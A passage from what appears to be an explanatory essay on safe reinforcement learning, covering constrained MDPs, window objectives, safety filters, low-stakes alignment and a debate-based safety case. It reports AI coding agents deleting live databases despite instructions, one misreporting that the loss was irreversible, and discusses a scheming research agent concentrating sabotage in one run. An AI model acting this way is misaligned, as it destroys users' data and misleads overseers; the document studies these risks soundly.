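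A deadline removes the problem. Over 10,000 steps, a risk of one in a million per step adds up to about 1 per cent, so either action is nearly optimal. The designer can work out in advance how many trials are needed to detect any risk large enough to matter over that period. However, these trials may end in failure, and the definition of learning that Alur and colleagues use allows the agent to return to its starting state.

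Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, extend the positive results to other kinds of objective. They show that an objective is learnable in this sense if a procedure can compute successive approximations of its value.

A deadline makes a goal learnable but doesn't by itself protect anyone. "The plant runs by step 11" is true of A, B and C. Alur and colleagues also point out that "again and again" and "eventually always" mean the same thing once a run has a fixed end, since both then concern only the last step. A plant could release gas until just before the deadline and still satisfy either of them. To protect the workers, the formula has to forbid the release at every step up to the deadline. (Software known as a shield can enforce formulas of this kind by blocking actions that would violate them.)

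Alur and colleagues study a softer alternative, discounted LTL, which also allows learning in a calculable number of steps. Its formulas have values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. Given a discount factor λ, "eventually" has the value λⁿ if the good event comes after n steps, and "always" has the value 1 − λⁿ if the first violation comes after n steps.

With λ = 0.99, "gas never escapes" scores 1 for A and 0 for the other three start-ups, which release gas at once. But a start-up that first releases gas after 1,000 clean steps still scores 0.99996, however long the release lasts.

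Discounted LTL can also favour a release that ordinary LTL would not. Suppose the plant is running cleanly and can reach the more productive state only if the agent releases gas for ten steps. The goal is to reach that state eventually and never to release gas. No policy can satisfy both parts, so every policy scores 0 in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL, a policy's score is the lower of the values for the two parts, and it is highest if the agent waits for 64 clean steps and then releases the gas.

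### Windows that slide along the run

Goals of the form "again and again" have the further weakness that they allow the gaps between repetitions to grow without limit. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, an agent earns 1 per step in one state but has to visit another state again and again. If it makes a visit after every k steps of earning, its average is k/(k + 2). By letting k grow forever, it reaches an average of 1 and still makes infinitely many visits. If the visits were safety inspections, the agent would go longer and longer without one.

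Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues proposed window objectives for such problems in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013). Earlier researchers had strengthened liveness by requiring good events within a fixed time, and window objectives apply the same idea to averages. Under one of them, the window mean payoff, the average from each position must reach a threshold within a set number of steps.

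The direct version applies this from the first step, while the prefix-independent version exempts early steps. The table gives the shortest window, in steps, that each start-up needs.

| Policy | Direct, threshold 0 | Direct, threshold 0.9 | Prefix-independent, threshold 0 | Prefix-independent, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10,010 | 100,100 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 9,911 | 91,001 | 1 | 1 |
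| D | fails for every length | fails for every length | 1 | fails for every length |

At a threshold of 0, the plant has to earn back what it lost in the release before the window ends. B loses 10,000 in ten steps and then needs another 10,000 steps to recover. C earns slightly more and needs about 100 fewer steps. A window of one week, or 168 hourly steps, therefore rules out both. Under the prefix-independent version, B and C pass even with a one-step window, and so does the ruined plant D if the threshold is 0.

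The direct version also handles late catastrophes, which discounting almost ignores. A release in the hundredth year violates the condition just as a release on the first day does, because a new window starts at every step. Output from earlier years can't make up for the loss, because each average starts at the first step of its window. C's higher output after the release can't make up for it either, unless the window is longer than a year.

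But the window limits the size of each loss, not the number of losses. With a one-week window and a threshold of 0, the agent can lose 167 points in one step, earn them back over the next 167 steps, and repeat this forever.

Deadlines cause another difficulty when behaviour is random. *Life Is Random, Time Is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) analyses window objectives in MDPs and gives the example of a computer server that has to answer requests. Suppose the server has an even chance of answering a waiting request at each step after the first. With probability 1, it answers every request eventually. The chance that it misses a 30-step deadline for a given request is about one in 537 million, but if requests never stop, it will miss the deadline infinitely often. Its probability of satisfying the window objective is then 0, for this deadline and for any longer one. An operator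 could still ask for a high probability of meeting every deadline over a fixed period, such as the next fifty years.

Counting the start of the run also makes the calculation harder. For averages, Brihaye and colleagues show that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether some policy satisfies the prefix-independent version with a given probability. The direct version is generally much harder because it includes a difficult kind of shortest-path problem, though it becomes easy again if the required probability is 1.

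To meet a window objective, the agent may have to remember how long the current window has been open and how far its total is below the threshold. It needs to track only the oldest open window, because any window that starts later closes at the same time or earlier. With whole-number rewards of up to 1,000 in size and a window of 168 steps, there are still about 28 million combinations of elapsed time and shortfall for each state of the plant.

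In 2026, Gaba combined guarantees of different strength. A sure guarantee holds for every possible outcome, as if an opponent controlled all the chance events, while an almost-sure guarantee holds with probability 1. An operator might want to guarantee a modest average surely and a higher average almost surely.

Meeting a modest threshold in every possible outcome can conflict with reaching a better state with probability 1. In Gaba's example, the agent can stay where it is and meet the threshold, or gamble on reaching the better state. If it keeps gambling until it succeeds, it reaches the better state with probability 1. But in the one outcome where every gamble fails, the reward is repeatedly too low, which breaks the sure guarantee. If the agent instead stops after a fixed number of gambles, it keeps the guarantee and can make the probability of reaching the better state as close to 1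 as it likes. If each gamble succeeds with probability one half, the chance that 20 in a row fail is less than one in a million. For a fixed window length, Gaba gives polynomial-time algorithms that decide when either kind of combination is possible.

This strategy relies on the exemption for early steps. Each failed gamble could cause a release, and 20 releases would not violate the objective. Gaba considers only prefix-independent windows, because the two guarantees are the same in the direct version. Any violation of the direct version shows up after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of events that can happen has a positive probability. An agent that satisfies the direct version with probability 1 therefore satisfies it in every possible outcome.

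## Limits on harm during learning and operation

A window objective limits how long the plant may take to make up a loss, but it still lets output offset harm in a single score. An operator can also measure harm separately and cap it.

### The constrained MDP

In a constrained MDP, every action yields a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward V(π) among the policies whose expected cost C(π) stays within a cap d:

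maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a driver who wants to arrive without leaving the road, speeding or hitting other cars.

With a separate cap on harm, the designer doesn't have to decide how much extra output would justify a given amount of harm. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing such methods, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) point out that a designer who puts penalties into the reward has to balance safety and performance by hand. In the plant, any fixed penalty for the release only delays the point at which the slightly more productive C overtakes the clean start-up A.

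From here on, the plant's reward is its output alone, and each step of release has a cost of 1. Policy A then has a cost of 0, and B, C and D each have a cost of 10.

### What the cap applies to

A cap on the long-run average cost fails in the same way as average reward. All four start-ups have an average cost of 0, so even a cap of 0 lets the agent choose C. The cap also allows the plant that releases gas at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever.

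A cap on the expected total cost does count the release. If the cap is 0.01, the agent can't choose C with certainty, because C costs 10. But it can choose C with a probability of one in 1,000 and A otherwise, for an expected cost of exactly 0.01. Efroni and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise in this way. Among 1,000 such plants, one would release gas on average. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticises caps on expected cost for permitting rare catastrophic failures in this way.

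According to Tomilin and colleagues, most applied work caps the discounted total of harm. This gives little weight to late harm. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one unit of harm per step, a ten-step release at the start adds about 9.6 to the total. The same release after 1,000 clean steps adds 0.0004, so even a cap of 0.001 allows it.

A cap at every step closes both gaps if it applies to what actually happens in every possible run. For example, "no gas at any step" leaves only A. A cap on the expected cost of each step is much weaker. If it allows 0.001 per step, the agent can take a one-in-1,000 chance of a release at every step, which over 50 years of hourly operation means an average of 438 steps with a release. A per-step cap above zero also doesn't limit accumulation, so a plant with a limit of five parts of gas per million can leak 4.9 parts per million at every step forever.

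| Behaviour | Average cost at most 0 | Expected total cost at most 0.01 | No gas at any step, in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| B, C or D | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| C with a chance of 1 in 1,000, otherwise A | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Releases at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

If costs are never negative, a cap of exactly zero on the expected total cost amounts to a ban on releases, because any chance of one would push the expectation above zero.

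### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

A learning agent doesn't know the costs beforehand, so it will sometimes exceed the cap. Theorists usually divide learning into K episodes that all start from the same state, and add up the violations. If Cₖ is the expected cost of the policy in episode k, they can do this in two ways:

weak violation = (C₁ − d) + (C₂ − d) + … + (C_K − d),

strong violation = max(0, C₁ − d) + max(0, C₂ − d) + … + max(0, C_K − d).

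In the weak sum, an episode below the cap offsets one above it. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations". Suppose a company starts 1,000 identical plants one after another, with a cap of 5 on each, and the agent alternates between C and A. The costs are 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on. The weak violation is zero, although 500 plants have released gas. The strong violation is 2,500.

The most widely used algorithms tend to alternate like this. A Lagrangian method turns the cap into a price λ on each unit of cost, and the agent maximises

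V(π) − λ × (C(π) − d).

The method raises the penalty per unit of harm after an episode above the cap and lowers it after an episode below. Over 50 years, C produces 4,380 more units than A, and its harm total is 10 higher. The agent therefore chooses C when the penalty is below 438 and A when it is above, so it switches back and forth between them. The older theorems prove only that the average over all episodes respects the cap.

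*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports such swings in a small random environment with five states, five actions and episodes of five steps. The standard method kept violating the constraint until the simulation ended. A higher learning rate made the swings more frequent but no smaller.

Efroni and colleagues had already shown that the strong violation grows at most with the square root of K for algorithms that solve a large optimisation problem before every episode. They left open whether Lagrangian methods, which need less computation, could match that bound. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) achieved the same rate with a Lagrangian method that still needs a lot of computation. The 2024 algorithm needs little. It adds terms to the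 score that favour randomised policies and keep the Lagrange multiplier small, which dampens the swings. Its bound grows with K^0.93, or about 380,000 after a million episodes if we ignore constants. This bound is weak, but it implies that the share of episodes that exceed the cap by any given margin goes to zero as K grows.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, do much better by adding a safety margin. If the cap is 25 and the margin is 10, the agent aims for a cost of 15, so an error of up to 10 does not push the cost over the cap. The margin shrinks as the agent learns, but no faster than the errors do. The strong violation grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes, K. The drawback is lost reward, whose bound grows with K^(5/6). That is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a square-root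 bound. Zuo and colleagues mention automated anaesthesia, where a few severe overdoses can do irreversible harm, however many other operations are careful.

Even a constant bound allows a finite number of catastrophes. With a cap of 0.01 per plant, every plant that starts with C adds 9.99 to the strong violation, so a bound of 50 allows five releases, all of which may come at the beginning. Because the violation measures expected cost, a policy with a one-in-1,000 chance of a release adds nothing to it. These theorems also assume that some policy stays strictly below the cap, which rules out a cap of zero. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists safety in every episode as a separate requirement.

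### Staying where return is possible

Müller and colleagues remark that exploring an unknown constrained MDP without violating its constraints requires further assumptions. Several methods rely on the designer's prior knowledge of the environment instead of a mentor.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel take their idea from how people learn to fly a model helicopter. A beginner lifts it slightly and sets it down again, staying low enough to land by switching it off. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an operator can recall the agent at a random moment and get it back to its home state with probability at least δ. The agent then explores as much as this constraint allows.

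Simpler definitions of safety don't work. A list of safe states is not enough, because an agent may survive one visit to a state but not many. Requiring that some way back always exists is not enough either, because the agent may not know which way it is. Suppose the way home is equally likely to lead through an upper or a lower corridor, and the wrong corridor is a dead end. A way home exists in both cases, but the agent has only an even chance of taking it.

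Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that a computer can check quickly. It averages over the possible transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about them. An action known to lead into a pit half the time incurs no penalty. If the action either always or never leads there, and both are equally likely, the penalty is 0.5, and the estimated chance of return drops from one half to zero. On simulated grids, including a map of Martian terrain, an agent using this test explored more than agents that ignored safety.

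The agent must start with beliefs about how its environment works, and these must let it use what it learns in one place to predict what will happen in another, so that it can judge a slope before driving onto it. The definition also protects only against traps. If the owners can shut the plant down again after start-up, an agent that releases gas for ten steps can still return to its home state, so B and C count as perfectly safe.

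Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, require every state the agent visits to have a safety value, such as the distance from a dangerous pressure, above a threshold. The agent doesn't know these values in advance but can measure the value of its current state. It enters a new state only if that state is safe and it can get there and back through safe states.

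The agent uses nearby measurements to judge states it hasn't visited. Suppose the safety threshold is 4, the value at the current valve setting is at least 4.6, and the value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. All settings up to 0.3 units away are safe, and measurements there may extend the safe region further. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach and leave.

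This method rules out temporary harm as well as traps, but it needs a set of safe states to start from, a complete and deterministic map of where each action leads, and a limit on how quickly safety can change. This limit is of little use where danger rises abruptly, and the same is true of the local generalisation that Plaut and colleagues assume for a mentor's answers. The agent also never finds a good region that it can reach only by crossing unsafe states.

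### Starting from a known safe policy

An operator who already has a safe policy, such as the clean start-up, can let the agent depart from it a little at a time. Efroni and colleagues describe methods that follow the known policy to build up a reserve of reward, then use that reserve to offset losses from experiments. With high probability, the agent has at every moment done almost as well as the known policy would have. They add that these methods are too cautious to perform well in practice.

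These limits can also be too permissive if harm is part of the reward. Under the plant's original reward, a ten-step release in a running plant lowers the total by 10,010 units. If the agent may fall 10 per cent short of the known policy, then after about 100,000 steps of clean operation it can cause such a release and still stay within the limit.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) measures harm separately from reward and uses a known safe policy as a fallback. Throughout an episode, the agent adds up the harm so far and pessimistically estimates how much more would occur if the safe policy finished the episode. It tries new actions only while the total stays within a cap. If the cap is 25 and the harm so far is 15, the agent can try an action after which the safe policy would add at most another 10. With high probability, every episode then stays within the cap, provided that the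 agent's model of its environment accurately represents its own uncertainty. The agent tries riskier behaviour only in simulation, using that model.

Plaut and colleagues list what two other algorithms need to satisfy constraints that are unknown at the start. The agent has to know a policy that stays strictly below the cap, somebody has to reset it periodically, and it has to observe the costs. A plant that starts up only once has no resets, and some costs, such as slow poisoning, may take years to appear.

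### Shields and safety filters

Oh and colleagues distinguish shields from safety filters. A shield is software that blocks actions to enforce safety formulas, and designers compute it from a simplified model with finitely many states, whereas a safety filter works on the original system.

A filter has to intervene before failure becomes unavoidable. For example, a car at full speed one metre from a wall has no safe action left. The filter therefore uses the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, whatever chance events occur. It allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in this set and replaces any other action with one that is.

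Oh and colleagues prove that an agent which trains and operates behind a perfect filter never fails, whatever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it, and the resulting policy gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In the plant, the filter blocks B, C and D, so the agent can learn to maximise output without accounting for gas. The owners still give up C's extra output, since no safe policy can produce it.

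The designer of a perfect filter must know every possible outcome of each action, and the agent must start in the safe set. If every available action has some chance of failure, however small, there is no safe set and the theorem guarantees nothing.

| Method | What the designer must know beforehand | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Return home (Moldovan and Abbeel) | Likely transitions, and how places resemble each other | Chance of return is at least δ |
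| Safe neighbours (Turchetta and colleagues) | Some safe states, all transitions, how fast safety can change | No unsafe state, with high probability |
| Safe fallback policy | One safe policy and a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty | Cap met in every episode, with high probability |
| Perfect filter (Oh and colleagues) | What counts as failure and every possible outcome of each action | No failure at all |

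### Counting harm during training

Researchers have measured harm during learning with standard tasks since OpenAI published Safety Gym in 2019. A simulated robot moves towards goals among hazards and collects a cost when it touches them. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) describes one of Safety Gym's measures, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that agents without a constraint earned high rewards in Safety Gym but broke the cost limits. Lagrangian methods kept to the limits more consistently than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts each change to the policy. Neither approach guarantees that any particular run is safe.

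Total cost doesn't show whether the harm came in one long stretch or many short ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. It also warns that an agent may learn to end its episodes early, which lowers its cost per episode.

Tomilin and colleagues ran one of the largest recent comparisons. They trained seven methods that limit cost and one that ignores it, for 500 million steps per run, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The cap on cost was 25 per episode. The table compares the method that ignores cost with the method that got the highest reward while finishing under the cap.

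| Task | Without constraint: reward | Cost | Best under the cap: reward | Cost | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past hazards (level 1) | 64.5 | 227.7 | 64.3 | 24.4 | 0.3% |
| Reach goals among hazards (level 1) | 36.6 | 100.4 | 34.3 | 24.9 | 6% |
| Circle inside a boundary (level 1) | 127.0 | 45.0 | 114.5 | 24.7 | 10% |
| Reach with an arm around hazards (level 1) | 205.9 | 84.8 | 176.6 | 6.2 | 14% |
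| Walk upright under a speed limit (level 1) | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 | 55% |
| Walk on two of six feet (level 3) | 15.6 | 135.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 99% |

In the last task, the methods that met the cap did so by hardly walking. No method was best everywhere. One Lagrangian method met the cap in 96 per cent of all cases but often earned little reward. P3O, which most often had the highest reward under the cap, met it in 71 per cent.

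These figures describe the final policies, and the violations were worse during training. In the speed-limit task, Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods that all finished under the cap, but three of them had exceeded it during training. P3O finished with a cost of 19 per episode, but its average over training was more than twice the cap. If every episode lasted the full 2,000 steps, its total cost over training was more than six million units above what the cap allowed. On two of the navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the cap because the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

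Oh and colleagues got much better results with a filter on two tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym. In one, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a wall. Before each action, the filter simulated the car taking that action and then trying to stop. If the car couldn't stop safely, the filter overrode the action.

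The car never hit anything in five training runs of 100,000 steps each on the goal task and five of 150,000 on the circle task. It earned at least as much reward as agents trained without the filter, and it learned the circle task faster because it lost no time to crashes. A second filter needed less computation because it used a learned estimate of danger instead of a simulation. It let some violations through, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary agent caused.

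Part of this success comes from the set-up. The filter had a simulator of the world the car drove in, and the researchers had already trained its emergency manoeuvres in simulation, so the count of zero covers only the later training. A stationary car is also safe, whereas a chemical plant in the middle of a reaction may have no state in which it can simply stop.

### Price or prohibition

The Lagrangian method shows that capping harm is similar to penalising it. At a penalty of 438 per unit of cost, an operator who penalises harm faces the same choice between A and C as one who caps it. The two approaches differ when C's benefit changes. If the plant runs for 100 years instead of 50, C's extra output doubles, and a fixed penalty of 438 no longer prevents the release. Under a cap of 0.01, the penalty rises to 876 and the permitted chance of a release stays at one in 1,000.

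A fixed penalty also has very different effects in different tasks. One method that Tomilin and colleagues tested subtracts each unit of cost from the reward. It ended with a cost of 1 per episode in the speed-limit task and 151 in the block-pushing task.

The weakness of a cap is that it gives an agent no reason to avoid harm below the limit. If C produced only one extra unit of output in 50 years, an agent with a cap of 0.01 would still choose C and accept its one-in-1,000 chance of a release, while an agent penalized 438 per unit of harm would not. The experiments show the same tendency. In the easiest version of the goal task, five of the seven methods used practically the whole allowance, finishing with measured harm between 24.8 and 25.2. An operator can combine the two approaches by penalizing every unit of harm and capping the total.

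The obvious alternative is to lower the cap, but each further reduction loses more reward than the last. Tomilin and colleagues found that an agent lost much more reward when they lowered the cap from 25 to 15 than it gained when they raised it to 35. The agent may also fail to stay under the lower cap. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), a Lagrangian agent was less safe and earned less reward with a cap of 2 than with a cap of 25. Another agent, SafeDreamer, brought violations close to zero but lost a lot of reward.

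Someone who thinks that no amount of output justifies blinding a worker will refuse to trade such injuries against output at any rate, and will reject any cap on them above zero. Moral philosophers call this absolutism. The choice is clear for an absolutist when a safe option exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will probably relieve it. Of two others, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. An absolutist and someone who weighs expected harm would both prescribe the first drug.

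Problems arise when every option carries some risk. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, he is innocent, so someone who refuses to take any chance of killing an innocent person can never shoot, however strong the evidence against him.

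The same rule would forbid most of ordinary life. Courts could never punish anyone, because they can never be completely certain of guilt. *Duty and Doubt* points out that people who drive to the shops for chocolate impose a small risk of serious harm on everybody they pass. No one could run a chemical plant either, since even the clean start-up has some chance of a burst pipe.

### Thresholds and how to add them up

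An absolutist can answer that an act is forbidden only if the chance of violating the duty exceeds some threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, mentions a similar proposal to ignore sufficiently small chances of wrongdoing altogether. Engineers do much the same when they build a filter. Oh and colleagues require a failure probability of exactly zero, but note that designers usually assume disturbances stay within some bound. A stronger gust of wind is possible, but the designers have judged it too improbable to include.

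Smith and Jackson object that a risk threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose the threshold is a 5 per cent chance of shooting an innocent person, and two skiers are each about to set off a separate avalanche. Each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so the rule permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8 per cent, so the rule forbids shooting both.

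This problem is much larger for a machine that acts every hour. If the plant's owners allow a one-in-a-million chance of a release at every step, the chance of at least one release in 50 years is 35 per cent. If they instead limit the risk over the whole 50 years to 1 per cent, the average risk per step can be at most about one in 44 million. But a company with 100 such plants would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one release over that period, so somebody has to decide whether the limit applies to each plant, the company or the industry.

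A related difficulty with ignoring small chances is that they can add up. An engineer who lists "a leak from valve 1", "a leak from valve 2" and so on may find each improbable enough to ignore, even though a leak from some valve is likely.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends the absolutist by appealing to individualism, the idea that duties are owed to each person separately. On this view, the evidence about one skier has no bearing on what we may do to the other, and the combined 7.8 per cent is not a risk to anybody in particular. The plant's owners would then naturally measure the risk to each worker and each neighbour separately. But if the threshold is 1 per cent and a release would expose each of 1,000 neighbours to an independent 0.9 per cent chance of blindness, the release would exceed nobody's limit, even though it would blind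 nine people on average.

Under individualism, risks still have to be added up over time, because one worker who stands next to the same valve for 50 years faces all of its small risks. The threshold therefore has to apply to that worker's total risk over the whole period, including the steps in which the agent is still learning.

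## When a short stretch of bad behaviour can be tolerated

Mentors, caps and safety filters each require supervision, reduce output or depend on prior knowledge. An operator can do without much of this protection if people can undo the harm from a short stretch of bad behaviour. Part of the disagreement about long-run objectives is therefore about the factual question of how often people can undo such harm.

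### The low-stakes condition

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions an AI system makes. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The condition excludes any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would come too late.

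In a low-stakes situation, designers don't have to foresee every tricky decision. They can train the system on the decisions that come up. When circumstances change, the system may do badly until retraining corrects it, but the loss is small because each decision matters little.

Christiano makes this precise with two numbers. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the expected outcome, assuming the system behaves well ever after. The other, k, is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The goal is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, of at most the order of

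ρ × k × √T

after T decisions. Like the regret bounds for average reward, this grows with the square root of time.

We can turn an ideal system, which makes every decision well, into the real one by replacing its decisions one at a time, in order, with those the real system made. Each replacement changes the expected outcome by at most ρ, and the changes add up to exactly the difference between the two systems' expected outcomes. Training the real system to reduce the loss from each decision therefore also reduces the total loss.

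Permanent damage counts here, unlike in asymptotic optimality, because ρ includes everything that follows from a decision. In the plant, choosing the ruinous start-up D instead of the clean start-up A loses about 448,000 units over 50 years of hourly steps. This single decision loses more than the plant could earn in the whole period, so the condition fails.

The delay k matters as much as ρ. Like other square-root bounds, this one is uninformative at first. If its constant is 1, it becomes informative only once T exceeds k². Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and retraining takes effect after five hours. Then k is 5,000, and the bound is uninformative for the first 25 million decisions, or almost three years. With a delay of six minutes, it becomes informative after ten hours.

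The argument also assumes a perfect objective, but Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the real effect of every decision, since some feedback arrives only years later. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has a proven square-root bound only for convex problems, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks anyway, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with that.

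He uses the condition to separate finding a good objective from preventing catastrophes, so that researchers can work on the objective first. He doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes, and he warns that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong. Even if every big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, an AI system can make things worse through a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

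### A safety case that depends on low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

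To make the agent honest, the developers train it through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge decides, and the winner gets the reward. The sketch argues in four steps:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below some level ε while the agent is in use.
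4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last two steps depend on the low-stakes condition. In the fourth step, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and then ask how many bad actions, Z, successful sabotage would take. Z should be large, because a separate checking process puts the finished paper through several debates and rejects it if it fails even one.

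Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and that one in 10,000 is bad. A 12-hour run then contains 1.2 bad actions on average. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors are independent, it succeeds in about one run in 1.7 million. If a single bad action is enough, as in a high-stakes setting, about 70 per cent of runs contain at least one.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic when the agent may be scheming. An agent that takes 12 bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others can have the same average error rate as an agent whose errors are independent, yet it can sabotage one run in ten. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread sabotage over several runs, but it doesn't stop the agent from concentrating its errors in a single run.

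Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the argument for continuous losses, with a bound of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. Because of the second term, the loss per decision never goes to zero. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this term alone is 100ρ after a million decisions and 1,000ρ after ten million. An operator who relies on the bound has to be able to live with a permanent trickle of errors.

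They say that steps 3 and 4 break down when the stakes are high. Step 4 fails by definition, since a few actions are then enough to cause a disaster. Step 3 fails because developers can no longer wait for mistakes and train them away. Developers would need some other guarantee that an agent that behaves well in training will also behave well in use, which is much harder to give.

It might help if developers applied the training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They could also look for ways to bring out the situations in which a model would misbehave, and train on those. Buhl and colleagues are "far from confident" in either idea. Even for low stakes, they don't consider the case strong with current techniques, partly because nobody knows how to ensure that a model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. They expect the low-stakes condition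 to fail for the most dangerous systems, and think it is mainly useful for earlier systems that could help with safety research.

### How much is irreversible

Kosoy and Cohen disagree about how often a mistake is permanent. Kosoy's delegative agent hands risky decisions to an advisor. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, she suggested extending her results beyond finite MDPs by assuming that the advisor never strays too far from the best course, measured by the time it would take to get back. A commenter objected that in the real world, getting back is usually impossible. Kosoy answered that "most superficially reasonable actions do not have irreversible consequences" of much importance. If so, the assumption holds approximately, and so does the guarantee.

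In their paper on curiosity and destruction, Cohen, Catt and Hutter doubt that treating every mistake as reversible is a good enough approximation. They write that assuming recoverability "may have led us entirely astray" in preparing agents for dangerous environments. They compare it with the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms built on that assumption often fail only slightly when the noise is different, but an algorithm that assumes recoverability may fail catastrophically, because the assumption excludes catastrophic failure.

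A guarantee about "most" actions is weak for a machine that acts quickly. At 1,000 actions an hour, even one harmful and irreversible action in a million means about nine a year. To support her guarantee, Kosoy would have to show that the total losses from irreversible actions stay small over the whole run, not just that such actions are a small share of all actions.

Kosoy's claim covers only actions that look reasonable, and her agent takes only actions that its advisor might take. The theorem about destruction concerns agents that try everything, reasonable or not. To refute Kosoy, Cohen and colleagues would have to show that reasonable-looking actions also cause serious, permanent harm, often enough to matter within the period an operator cares about.

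Both sides also need to say what counts as getting back, since a plant can return to normal output while its workers stay blind.

### What AI agents have deleted so far

Since 2025, AI agents with access to real computer systems have provided some evidence about when a short stretch of bad behaviour can be tolerated. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin. The engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin had told it not to touch anything. The agent then told him that he couldn't reverse the deletion. Lemkin lost time, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive promised him a refund.

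A faster accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which erased the live database and its regular backups in about nine seconds. The lost data included three months of reservations.

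The disruption lasted 30 hours, 12,000 times as long as the deletion. Railway, the hosting company, restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with the founder. The outage hurt both PocketOS and its customers, some of whom had to stop doing business until it ended, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

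Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer lost the rest. In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that he recovered them, with some trouble, only because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

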